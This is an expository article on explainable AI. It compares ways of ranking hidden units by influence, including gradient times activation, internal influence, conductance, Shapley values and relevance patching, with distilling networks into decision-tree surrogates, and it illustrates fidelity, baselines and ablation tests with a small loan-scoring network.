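# Explaining neural network outputs through influential units, ensemble members and distilled decision trees

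## Two ways to explain a network's output

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as the entries on a loan application or the pixels of a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for each possible answer. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs fit a collection of examples, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. The network can be accurate even though no one can state why a given input leads to a given output.

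Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to find the reasons for a model's output. Many of its methods rank the input features or look up similar training examples. Researchers can instead identify the internal parts of the network that produced the output, or fit a simpler model, usually a decision tree, that imitates the network and is easier to read.

### Networks, ensembles and trees

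Suppose a lender has a very small network. Its inputs are an applicant's income and debt, both in units of £10,000, and it computes two intermediate numbers and then a score:

$$A = \max(0,\ 2\cdot\text{debt} - \text{income}), \qquad B = \max(0,\ \text{income} - 2), \qquad \text{score} = 3A - B$$

A positive score means the network predicts that the applicant will default, so the lender refuses the loan. *A* and *B* are hidden units, also called neurons, which are numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. A hidden unit's value on a given input is its activation. For an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £20,000, both activations are 1 and the score is 2, so the lender refuses. Real networks have many layers of hidden units. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) uses an image classifier, VGG16, in which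 one layer alone has 4,096 units.

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one number feeding into it changes slightly and the others at the same level stay fixed. If *A* rises by 0.1, the score rises by 0.3, so the gradient of the score with respect to *A* is 3. The gradient with respect to *B* is −1. Gradients describe only small changes. For someone who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, unit *A* is at zero and stays there if the debt grows slightly. The gradient of the score with respect to debt is therefore zero, although doubling the debt would lead to a refusal.

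An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs a fixed rule combines into one prediction. The commonest rule is averaging: if three ensemble members put the chance of default at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the ensemble's answer is 0.4. A mixture of experts also combines several sub-models, known as experts, but it has an extra component, the router, which computes a new set of weights for every input:

$$F(x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, f_k(x), \qquad \sum_k w_k(x) = 1$$

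Here $f_k(x)$ is the output of expert *k* and $w_k(x)$ is its routing weight. With routing weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the same three outputs combine to 0.61, though the weights would be different for another applicant.

A decision tree is a sequence of tests on the input. One tree for the lender's problem starts with the test "is the debt above £15,000?" If not, the tree predicts repayment. If so, a second test follows, "is the income below £35,000?", and the tree predicts default for yes and repayment for no. Each test is a split, each end point with its prediction is a leaf, and the sequence of answers that leads to a leaf is a path. Trees serve as explanations mostly because a person can follow a path by hand. Programs usually grow a tree from the top, choosing at each step the split that leaves the cases in each branch most alike. This is a shortcut, because finding the best possible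 tree is hard. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no one knows a method that is fast in every case. Exact algorithms have nevertheless improved considerably in recent years.

### Pointing to a part, or reading a stand-in

Unit *A* added 3 to the refused applicant's score and unit *B* subtracted 1, so *A* caused the refusal. Anyone with access to the network can check this by setting *A* to zero. The score then falls from 2 to −1 and the loan is approved. Tracking these contributions is harder in a network with thousands of units, so researchers first rank the units by an influence score, typically computed from gradients. In both cases, the explanation identifies a part of the original network (the trained network whose outputs someone wants to explain) and assigns an amount to it.

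The other strategy leaves the original network closed. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call the original model the teacher and the simpler imitation the surrogate, and they write the task as a minimisation. With *f* for the teacher and *g* for the surrogate, it reads:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, f) + \lambda R(g)$$

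The set $\mathcal{G}$ contains the kinds of model that a person can read, such as trees or short lists of rules. *L* grows as the surrogate's answers move away from the teacher's, *R* grows with the surrogate's size, and λ sets how much closeness to the teacher the researcher will give up for a smaller model. Training one model on another's outputs instead of the true labels is called distillation, and it takes very little code. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), a few lines train a neural network, collect its predicted labels, and fit a tree at most three splits deep to them. An ordinary tree-learning program fits the tree, and the only change is that it receives the network's predictions instead of the true labels.

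Someone who explains an output by naming unit *A* is making a claim about the inside of the network, whereas someone who presents a tree is claiming only that the tree and the network give similar outputs for similar inputs. This difference is easy to underestimate because a tree with sensible splits looks so much like an account of how the network reached its answer.

Two networks can give identical outputs but respond differently when one unit is set to zero. Suppose unit *A* in the lender's network is replaced by two identical copies, each with a weight of 1.5 instead of 3. Every output stays the same, so any surrogate that fits the old network fits the new one equally well. But setting one copy to zero now lowers the applicant's score only to 0.5, and the lender still refuses. No surrogate can show this difference, not even the exact surrogates that Vidal and Ferry describe, which give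 the teacher's answer on every possible input.

A surrogate that only approximates the network's outputs may also rely on different inputs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, therefore lists a separate check. For each case, the researcher computes which input features matter most to the surrogate and to the original model, then measures how far the two lists overlap. The check is worth running, but because it compares only inputs, it cannot show whether the network contains one copy of unit *A* or two.

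Looking inside the network has three limitations. First, "Unit *A* drove the refusal" is of no use until someone works out that *A* stands for debt above half of income, and in a large network, working out what a unit stands for is often harder than finding the unit. Second, this kind of explanation gives no rule for the next applicant, whereas a tree does. Third, it requires the network's internal numbers, which an outsider seldom has. A surrogate needs only inputs and the network's outputs for them.

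### Fidelity and accuracy

The target of a surrogate is another model, as Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, points out, whereas the simple models of the sciences have some phenomenon in the world as their target. Two different questions about quality follow. Fidelity is the share of inputs, from a stated distribution, on which the surrogate and the original network give the same answer. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the true answer. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

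$$\text{fidelity}(g, f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)], \qquad \text{accuracy}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The accuracy of the surrogate has the same formula with *g* in place of *f*. Here are ten invented borrowers whose loans have run their course, with the predictions of a network and of a tree distilled from it:

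| Borrower | What happened | Network | Tree | Same answer? | Network right? | Tree right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | repay | repay | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | defaulted | default | default | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | repaid | default | default | yes | no | no |
| 4 | repaid | repay | repay | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | defaulted | default | default | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | repaid | repay | repay | yes | yes | yes |
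| 7 | defaulted | repay | repay | yes | no | no |
| 8 | repaid | repay | repay | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 | defaulted | default | default | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | repaid | repay | default | no | yes | no |
| **Share** | | | | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.7** |

The network and the tree are both wrong about borrowers 3 and 7, and both cases count in full towards fidelity. They should, because a surrogate that corrected the network's mistakes would be a worse description of the network. If borrower 10 had defaulted, the tree would have been more accurate than the network, 0.8 against 0.7, and fidelity would still have been 0.9.

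When the answers are classes, the two measures cannot drift apart without limit. One model can be right where the other is wrong only on a case where their answers differ, so their accuracies differ by at most one minus the fidelity. Numerical outputs offer no such simple guarantee. There the usual measure of closeness is R squared, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

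$$R^2(g, f) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i) - g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar f)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the network's average output. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate reached an R squared of 0.92 against the network. Against the true costs the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67, which is lower than the 0.78 of a plain linear model that Eshbaugh had trained directly on the data. It is one dataset and one kind of surrogate, but one case is enough to show that a good imitation of a good predictor can be a mediocre predictor.

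Fidelity is more practical to measure than accuracy because it needs no true answers. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot compute accuracy on them, but it can compute fidelity by running both models on them. The result depends on which people it picks. For someone who earns £30,000 and owes £16,000, the small network above gives a score of −0.4, which means approval, while the small tree predicts default. Each such applicant added to the sample lowers the tree's fidelity, so a fidelity figure means little without the distribution of applicants used to measure it.

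Definitions of fidelity also vary. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines it as the average loss between surrogate and original, so lower values are better. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction for all kinds of explanation, between "decision accuracy", whether the system's judgment is correct, and "explanation accuracy", whether the explanation correctly describes how the system reached it. An explanation can correctly describe how a system reached a wrong decision, and this kind is the most useful for finding errors.

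### What to settle before running a method

Most methods return an answer even if the user has no definite question, and the first part of that question is which output to explain. A classifier produces one score per class, so a user can ask why the network gave a photograph a high sports-car score, or why it scored the photograph higher as a sports car than as a convertible. The second question is about the difference between two scores, which a hidden unit that raises both equally does not affect. Leino and colleagues asked both questions about one photograph. The units with the most influence on the sports-car score corresponded to the wheel and the side of the car, which a convertible also has. The unit with the most influence on the difference between the scores corresponded to the hard top. The same choice arises with language models. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow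 in BERT* (2020) examines why a model fills a gap with "is" instead of "are".

Explanations also differ in the range of inputs they cover, which can be one case, all cases of one class, or everything the network will receive. A local explanation is meant to hold for a single input or its surroundings, and a global explanation for all inputs. Changing the range means averaging influence scores over a different set of cases, or fitting a new surrogate. A local surrogate needs to match the network only in a neighbourhood of the chosen input, which the researcher has to define. A global surrogate doesn't require this decision, but *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that it can smooth away regions where the network behaves differently. The paper proposes reporting how many test cases have an acceptable local fit and flagging the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable.

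Who reads the explanation and what they use it for matter just as much. Phillips and colleagues observe that a detailed explanation may accurately reflect the system's processing and still be of little use to some audiences, while a short one may be easy to follow but incomplete. Which measurements matter depends on the use. Someone who wants to understand the network needs a surrogate with high fidelity, but someone who wants to replace the network with the tree should care about the tree's accuracy and has little reason to preserve the network's errors. In high-stakes settings, replacing the network is worth considering before trying to explain it. Vidal and Ferry cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that a model people can read directly is preferable wherever one is adequate.

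Different people may want different explanations of the same loan refusal. NIST, the US standards institute that published the report by Phillips and colleagues, contrasts a software designer, who might want to improve the system, with an applicant who wants to know why it turned her down. An auditor's interest differs from both.

The applicant with £30,000 of income and £20,000 of debt wants to know what she could change. Her question is local, meaning it concerns a single decision. *Annexe 3*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, describes counterfactual explanations for such decisions, which state which inputs would have to differ for the outcome to improve. In the lender's small network, the score reaches zero at a debt of about £16,700, so paying off roughly £3,300 would be enough. The small tree's threshold is £15,000, so an applicant who relied on it would pay off £5,000,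 about £1,700 more than the network required. The tree may be a fair summary of the lender's decisions in general and still be a poor guide to what she should change.

The developer wants to know whether something is broken. If the application form records joint debts twice, the value of unit *A* will be too high for every refused applicant with a joint debt. The developer needs to find that unit, see which inputs feed it, and look at other refusals in which it was high. This requires an explanation of the network's internal workings, because a tree that imitated the faulty scores well would reproduce the fault without showing where it is.

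The auditor needs to know whether refusals across the whole loan book follow a rule that the lender may lawfully use, and whether the same rule applies to every group of applicants. That requires a global explanation, probably a surrogate, since an outside auditor may be able to query the network but not inspect its internals. The auditor should also ask for the surrogate's fidelity, or how often it matches the network, for each group separately. If a group makes up 5 per cent of applicants, a tree can match the network on 95 per cent of all cases and still mispredict the network's decision for every member of that group.

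## Ranking hidden units by influence

To rank a network's hidden units, a developer chooses a layer, an output quantity, a set of inputs and a formula for the influence score. A program then computes the score for every unit in the layer on every chosen input, averages each unit's scores and sorts the units by their averages. Different choices can produce different rankings for the same network, and more than one ranking can be correct.

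### The layer, the output quantity and the inputs

Choosing a layer splits the network into two parts. The first turns an input $x$ into activations $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and the second, $g$, turns those activations into the output quantity, so $F(x) = g(z_1, \dots, z_n)$. In image networks, units are grouped into filters. A filter applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the image, which produces a grid of activations. Researchers usually add up the scores across this grid and rank whole filters.

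The choice of output quantity can change which filter ranks first, because the gradient of a difference between two scores is the difference between their gradients. Suppose a filter that detects wheels has a gradient of 0.8 for both the sports-car score and the convertible score, while a filter that detects hard tops has gradients of 0.3 and −0.4. The wheel filter ranks first on the sports-car score. On the sports-car score minus the convertible score, its gradient is zero, and the hard-top filter ranks first with 0.7. Leino and colleagues found this pattern in VGG16 beyond the single photograph where the explanation moved from the wheel to the roof. When they ranked filters on the difference for several sports-car photographs, the highest-ranked filter picked out the top of the car in most of them.

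The ranking also depends on whether influence is measured on a class's probability or on its raw score, which the network computes just before it converts scores to probabilities. Leino and colleagues used probabilities, whereas *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) used raw scores. A probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so a unit can raise the probability of "sports car" just by lowering the score for "convertible". A ranking based on the raw sports-car score would not reflect this effect.

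Averaging influence over many inputs suits a question about a whole class, but if a unit raises the score on half the inputs and lowers it equally on the rest, its average influence is zero. Leino and colleagues tested how much information averaging loses on five randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they switched off units in order of influence, the class score fell almost as fast with one order for the whole class as with a separate order for each photograph.

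### Activation, gradient times activation and internal influence

The simplest measure of influence is a unit's activation $z_j$. For the refused applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £20,000, the lender's units *A* and *B* both have an activation of 1, so they tie, although *A* added 3 to her score and *B* subtracted 1. Both are ReLUs, a common type of unit that replaces negative values with zero, so their activations cannot show whether they raise or lower the output. Activation also doesn't depend on the later layers, so a unit with a large activation ranks high even if no later layer uses it.

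Gradient times activation corrects both faults:

$$\text{score}_j = z_j \cdot \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}$$

*A* now gets 1 × 3 = 3 and *B* gets 1 × (−1) = −1. These are exactly the amounts they added to the lender's score, because the score is a weighted sum of *A* and *B*. In most networks the layers after the cut are not linear, so the gradient gives the output's slope only near the current activation. Multiplying the gradient by the whole activation assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero.

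Internal influence, the score that Leino and colleagues proposed, drops the activation and averages the gradient over inputs drawn from a chosen distribution $P$:

$$\chi_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z(x)}\right]$$

If $P$ contains a single input, internal influence is the gradient at that input. Leino and colleagues justify the formula by proving that, for input features, only the averaged gradient meets three conditions. In a linear model, a feature's influence must equal its coefficient. Influence must depend only on gradients at inputs that occur in $P$. When two distributions are mixed, their influences must mix in the same proportions. Two further conditions extend the result to hidden units. Captum, a software library for PyTorch networks, includes an implementation of internal influence.

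Internal influence leaves out a unit's activation, so it can be high even when the unit adds nothing to the score. In the lender's network, *A* has an internal influence of 3 for every applicant, including the one who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. For that applicant, *A*'s activation is zero, so *A* adds nothing to the score. The 3 correctly describes how sensitive the score is to *A*, but a reader who takes it as the reason for the decision will be misled.

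### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted scores that account for the output in full. They started from integrated gradients, an existing method for scoring input features, which requires a baseline: a reference input $x'$, such as a black image, to compare with the actual input $x$. The method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way. Conductance is the portion of this sum that passes through a given hidden unit:

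$$\text{Cond}_j(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where the program evaluates both gradients at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The first implementation was so slow that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their main removal test to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then showed that the same quantity has a much cheaper form. Divide the path into $T$ small steps, with points $x^{(0)} = x'$ to $x^{(T)} = x$. At each step, multiply the gradient at the unit by the change in the unit's activation, and add up the products:

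$$\text{Cond}_j(x) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{x^{(t)}} \left( z_j(x^{(t)}) - z_j(x^{(t-1)}) \right)$$

This form also shows why conductance satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores in one layer sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Over a tiny step, the output changes by the sum, across all units in the layer, of each unit's gradient times its change in activation. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives the total change in output. This holds for each layer separately, so adding scores from two layers would count the same change twice.

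Three tiny networks, each with one hidden unit $y$, show where the scores differ. The baseline is 0 in each, and the internal influence is the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input.

| | Saturation | Wrong sign | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | y = 2x | y = −x | y = x |
| Output | min(y, 1) | y | max(y − 1, 0) |
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| **Change in output from baseline** | **1** | **−1** | **0.1** |
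| Activation | 2 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | +1 | 0.09 |
| Conductance | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |

In the first network, $y$ is 2 and the output has reached its maximum of 1. A small change in $y$ has no effect, so the gradient is 0 at both $y$ and the input, although setting $y$ to zero would lower the output to 0. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises with $y$ until $x$ reaches one half. Over that stretch the gradient is 1 and $y$ grows by 1, which gives a conductance of 1. In the third network, the output starts to rise only when $y$ passes 1, but gradient times activation treats it as if it had risen at that final slope all the way from zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues devised all three examples, but two contain errors as printed. The first has max(y, 1) where their reasoning requires min(y, 1), and the third has an input just below 1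 where it requires one just above.

In the second network, the output fell by 1, but internal influence is +1. Dhamdhere and colleagues count this as a plain error. Leino and colleagues reply that their score measures sensitivity, meaning what would happen if $y$ rose a little, and that the output would indeed rise. They see no reason why sensitivities should sum to the change in output. Their reply is sound for a measure of sensitivity, but someone who wants to know why an output is low needs the −1. These examples also favor conductance, because completeness forces the right answer when a layer has only one unit.

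Later papers use the name "integrated gradients" for hidden-unit measures that differ from conductance and from each other. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants. One multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the unit's activation, which matches conductance only if the activation changes at a constant rate along the path. The other holds the input fixed and moves the activation from its baseline value to its actual value. The paper also notes that recent benchmarks use these variants but leave out conductance.

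### How the baseline changes a score

Conductance explains a difference between two outputs, so its values depend on the baseline. In the lender's network the scores are easy to compute, because the score is a weighted sum: each unit's conductance is its weight times the change in its activation. Here is the refused applicant, whose score is 2, against three baselines:

| Baseline applicant | A at baseline | B at baseline | Score at baseline | Conductance of A | Conductance of B | Sum |
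|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No income, no debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Income £30,000, debt £10,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Income £50,000, debt £20,000 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Unit *B*, which depends only on income, goes from −1 to 0 to +2 across the three baselines. All three values are correct, each for its own baseline. The applicant's earnings count in her favour when she is compared with someone who has no income. Her lower earnings account for the whole gap of 5 points between her and someone who owes the same but earns £50,000, with 3 points coming through *A* and 2 through *B*. This third baseline is the right one if she wants to know why the lender approved that person and refused her. The first baseline, with no income and no debt, is a conventional blank input that is unlikely to match anyone who applied.

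Blank baselines also cause problems with images. The formula for conductance contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero wherever both the image and the baseline are black. Black pixels therefore add nothing to any unit's conductance, even if the network uses them to recognise a black cat. Leino and colleagues also warn that the intermediate images between a black baseline and a photograph may be unlike anything in the training data, and that a network's behaviour on such inputs is unpredictable.

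With language models, researchers can often write a baseline that differs from the input in one respect. Arora and colleagues studied how a model chooses between "are" and "is" after "The parents", using "The parent" as the baseline. A unit with the same activation on both phrases gets a score of zero, so the ranking contains only units whose activation depends on whether the noun is singular or plural. They also tried a baseline of zero activation, which is useful for the many behaviours where nobody knows what the matched phrase should be. The resulting ranking is less specific, because any active unit that affects the output can receive a score.

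### Units that duplicate each other

Influence scores can mislead when two units do the same job. Suppose the output is $\max(h_1, h_2)$ and both units equal 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so removing one unit at a time gives both a score of zero, even though removing both brings the output to 0. Gradient-based scores can also miss this overlap. The gradient has no single value at an exact tie, and if $h_1$ is 1.01 instead of 1, gradient times activation gives $h_1$ a score of 1.01 and $h_2$ a score of zero. Conductance gives the same scores if both units grow from zero in proportion.

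The Shapley value, a formula from the theory of cooperative games, handles this case by considering a unit's effect in every possible company. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ units, and let $V(S)$ be the result when only the units in the set $S$ are active. The Shapley value of unit $j$ is:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

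An equivalent procedure is to switch the units on one by one, record how much each adds, and average over all possible orders. In the example there are two orders, and whichever unit comes first adds 1 while the other adds 0, so each unit gets one half. When $h_1$ is 1.01, the values are 0.51 and 0.5, so the tiny difference between the units now changes their values only slightly.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the formula to image networks. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing up a result that meets their three conditions: a unit that never changes the result gets zero, two interchangeable units get the same amount, and if the result is a sum of two measures, each unit's value is the sum of its values under those measures. For $V$ they used a measure of the network's performance, such as its accuracy on a batch of photographs. They switched off a filter by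 fixing its output at its average over a set of images, so that later layers still received values of the usual size.

The exact formula requires too much computation for a real network. Inception-v3, one of the networks that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters, and the number of subsets doubles with each filter. They therefore sampled random orders in which to remove the filters. They stopped following an order once the network had lost too many filters to work, and they stopped sampling filters that clearly fell inside or outside the top 100. Each shortcut reduced the computation by about a factor of ten.

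Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced Inception-v3 to random guessing, while ranking by conductance required removing twice as many. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that made a face classifier less accurate for some groups. Removing the worst filters by Shapley value raised accuracy on a balanced set of faces from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent, while removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised it to 88.7 per cent. Part of this advantage arises because the Shapley values measured effects on accuracy, which the test also measured, whereas conductance starts from the score on a single image.

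A unit's Shapley value also doesn't show whether another unit can replace it. If the output were the average of $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead of the maximum, each unit would again get one half, but removing one would halve the output rather than leave it unchanged. Anyone who plans to remove a single unit therefore needs to test that removal directly.

### The 2018 comparison on an image network

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared activation, gradient times activation, internal influence and conductance on a version of Inception trained on ImageNet. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest influence scores under each method, removed them one at a time, and measured how far the raw score of the predicted class fell. They then computed the linear correlation between the influence scores and these falls. They repeated the test on 100 inputs to a 256-filter text network that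 classified reviews as positive or negative. In a separate test, they used each method to choose a few image filters and trained a simple classifier on those filters alone to tell five classes apart. The table gives the combined accuracy over four sets of five classes.

| Score | Correlation with single removals, images | Correlation with single removals, reviews | Classifier accuracy, 5 filters | Classifier accuracy, 20 filters |
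|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.52% | 60.45% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 | 48.50% | 72.50% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.85% | 87.79% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.94% | 84.39% |

Gradient times activation has the highest correlations, but Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test favours it. Removing one filter and leaving the rest alone is close to computing a gradient with a large step:

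$$g(z) - g(z \text{ with } z_j = 0) \;\approx\; z_j \cdot \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}$$

The right-hand side is gradient times activation, so the test compares the score with the quantity it approximates. This objection is fair, and it matters because removing a single unit can have no effect even when the unit contributes to the output, as the example of the duplicated units shows. Another weakness is that each correlation covers only the ten filters that its own score picked, so 0.79 and 0.92 describe different sets of filters.

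Removing filters together is a better test of whether a ranking has found the filters that the prediction depends on. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters in order of conductance until the network changed its prediction, which took 3.7 filters on average. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When they removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only 5 of the 100 images. They gave no matching figure for gradient times activation, conductance's closest rival, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two is better.

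In the classifier test, conductance is ahead by about 12 percentage points with five filters and by 3 with twenty. With only about 20 test images per class, the smaller gap may be chance. The evidence against activation is much stronger, since it came last in nearly every comparison.

The negative correlation for internal influence on reviews shows that the wrong-sign problem in the example also occurs in a working network. Internal influence omits the factors for how far the input and the activation moved from the baseline. The numbers that represent words in this network were mostly negative, so omitting these factors reversed many signs. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested only one version of internal influence, averaged along the path from a blank baseline. Leino and colleagues designed the score to work with any distribution of inputs, and their experiments mostly averaged over real images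 of a class.

### Scores for large models

Removing units one at a time takes one run of the network per unit. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that Arora and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, each with 14,336 hidden units in a part called the MLP, or about 459,000 units in all. Each unit has a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so testing them all on a single ten-token prompt would take more than 4.5 million runs, and researchers normally want averages over hundreds of prompts. Using gradients takes far less computation, because one backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, gives the gradient at every unit. Conductance and its variants need a backward pass for each step on the path, and Arora and colleagues used ten steps for the variant they ran.

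The obvious economy is to use a single gradient, with all the trouble that saturation causes. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from 2015, offers a way round it. It starts with the output score and hands it back through the network layer by layer, and each unit passes its share on to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For a layer of weighted sums, with activations $a_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$, the basic rule is:

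$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

In the lender's network, the refused applicant's score is 2, made up of 3 from *A* and −1 from *B*. Unit *A* therefore receives 3/2 of the score, which is 3, and *B* receives −1/2, which is −1. This matches gradient times activation, and *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two methods always agree on linear layers. The shares can become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Other versions of the rule reduce this effect or give more weight to the positive contributions.

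The methods differ at the nonlinear steps. In the saturation example, when $y$ is 2, the output min(y, 1) is 1, which is half of $y$. The program can treat this ½ as a fixed multiplier, even though it would change with $y$. The unit then gets 2 × ½ = 1, which equals its conductance, and the calculation needs no path or baseline.

RelP, short for relevance patching, uses these fixed multipliers to estimate what happens when a unit takes the activation it has on another input. With $x$ as the original input and $x'$ as the other one, the score is:

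$$\text{RelP}_j = \left( z_j(x') - z_j(x) \right) \cdot \rho_j$$

The coefficient $\rho_j$ replaces the gradient. It comes from a backward pass that treats some parts of the calculation as constants, such as the divisor that rescales activations between layers. When a network multiplies two activations, such as 2 and 3, gradient times activation assigns the full product of 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. RelP halves both amounts so that they sum to 6. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of units.

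Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against the effects of actual replacements on 100 pairs of sentences, in which a model had to work out who received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects rose from 0.006 with ordinary gradients to 0.956 with RelP. The improvement was smaller in Qwen2-7B, one of the largest models they tried, where the correlation rose from 0.471 to 0.622. For the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, ordinary gradients were slightly better than RelP.

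Holding parts of the network constant also hides some effects. In language models, attention weights determine how much each word draws on the others, and Arora and colleagues kept these weights fixed. Their version of RelP therefore misses any influence a unit has by changing the attention weights. The rules also have to suit the model's architecture, so researchers have to choose them again for each new one.

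Researchers continue to use RelP on larger models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies it to single units of Gemma 3 27B. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses a smaller model, Pythia-1B, to compare RelP's ranking with that of an eight-step version of integrated gradients. The two methods shared 44 of their top 50 units. After the researchers tested the candidates by intervening on them, 18 units remained, all of which were in the top 35 of both rankings.

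## Testing the ranked units and naming what they do

An influence score is an estimate, so a developer tests it by changing the ranked units while the network runs and measuring the output again. A successful test shows that certain units affect the output but not what they respond to, which the developer has to work out and test separately for each unit.

### Removing units and keeping units

A developer can test the top-ranked units in two basic ways. The first is to remove them and leave everything else running. If the output hardly changes, those units were not necessary for it. The second is to remove everything else. If the output stays about the same, the top-ranked units are enough to produce it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, call the property checked by the first test comprehensiveness and the property checked by the second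 sufficiency.

A unit can pass one test and fail the other. When two units do the same job, either is enough alone, so neither is necessary. When the output is the product of two units, both are necessary and neither is enough alone. Kadem and Zheng cite a 2019 experiment on BERT, a language model with 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between words. When the experimenters removed the heads one at a time, most removals had little effect. Those heads may be unimportant, or other heads may do the same job.

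Arora and colleagues use two formulas that put both tests on one scale. Let $m(M)$ be the average output quantity of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the average when every candidate unit is ablated. Let $m(C)$ be the average when only the chosen units still work, and $m(\bar C)$ the average when only the other units do:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

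Suppose the full model scores 5.0 and the fully ablated one scores 1.0, leaving a difference of 4.0 to explain. The chosen units alone score 4.6, so their faithfulness is (4.6 − 1.0)/4.0 = 0.9. The remaining units alone score 1.4, which gives a completeness of (1.4 − 1.0)/4.0 = 0.1. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Conductance has an unrelated property that is also called completeness.

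The two values need not add up to 1. With two interchangeable units, choosing one gives a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 1, which shows that the other is a spare. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. In the lender's network, the refused applicant's score is 2, but with zero ablation unit *A* alone gives 3 because unit *B* no longer subtracts anything. The faithfulness of *A* is then 1.5, a worse match than 1. Averages can also hide errors. If the full model scores 5 on every input and the chosen units score 9 on half the inputs and 1 on the rest, the average is still 5 and faithfulness is 1, although every output is wrong by 4.

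### What replaces a removed unit

A network cannot run with a number missing, so the developer has to put some other value in the unit's place. Suppose *A* averages 0.5 over all the lender's applicants. The choice of value changes what happens to the refused applicant:

| Ablation | Value of A | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | refuse |
| Zero | 0 | −1 | approve |
| Mean | 0.5 (average applicant) | 0.5 | refuse |
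| Swapped input | 2 (another applicant) | 5 | refuse |

Zero is the easiest value to use, but it has no special meaning in many networks. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and swapped-input ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every input is an English sentence that stops just before a verb, the average activation still encodes that a verb comes next. Preserving this constant information is useful for isolating a narrow task, but it makes the result depend on which inputs are chosen.

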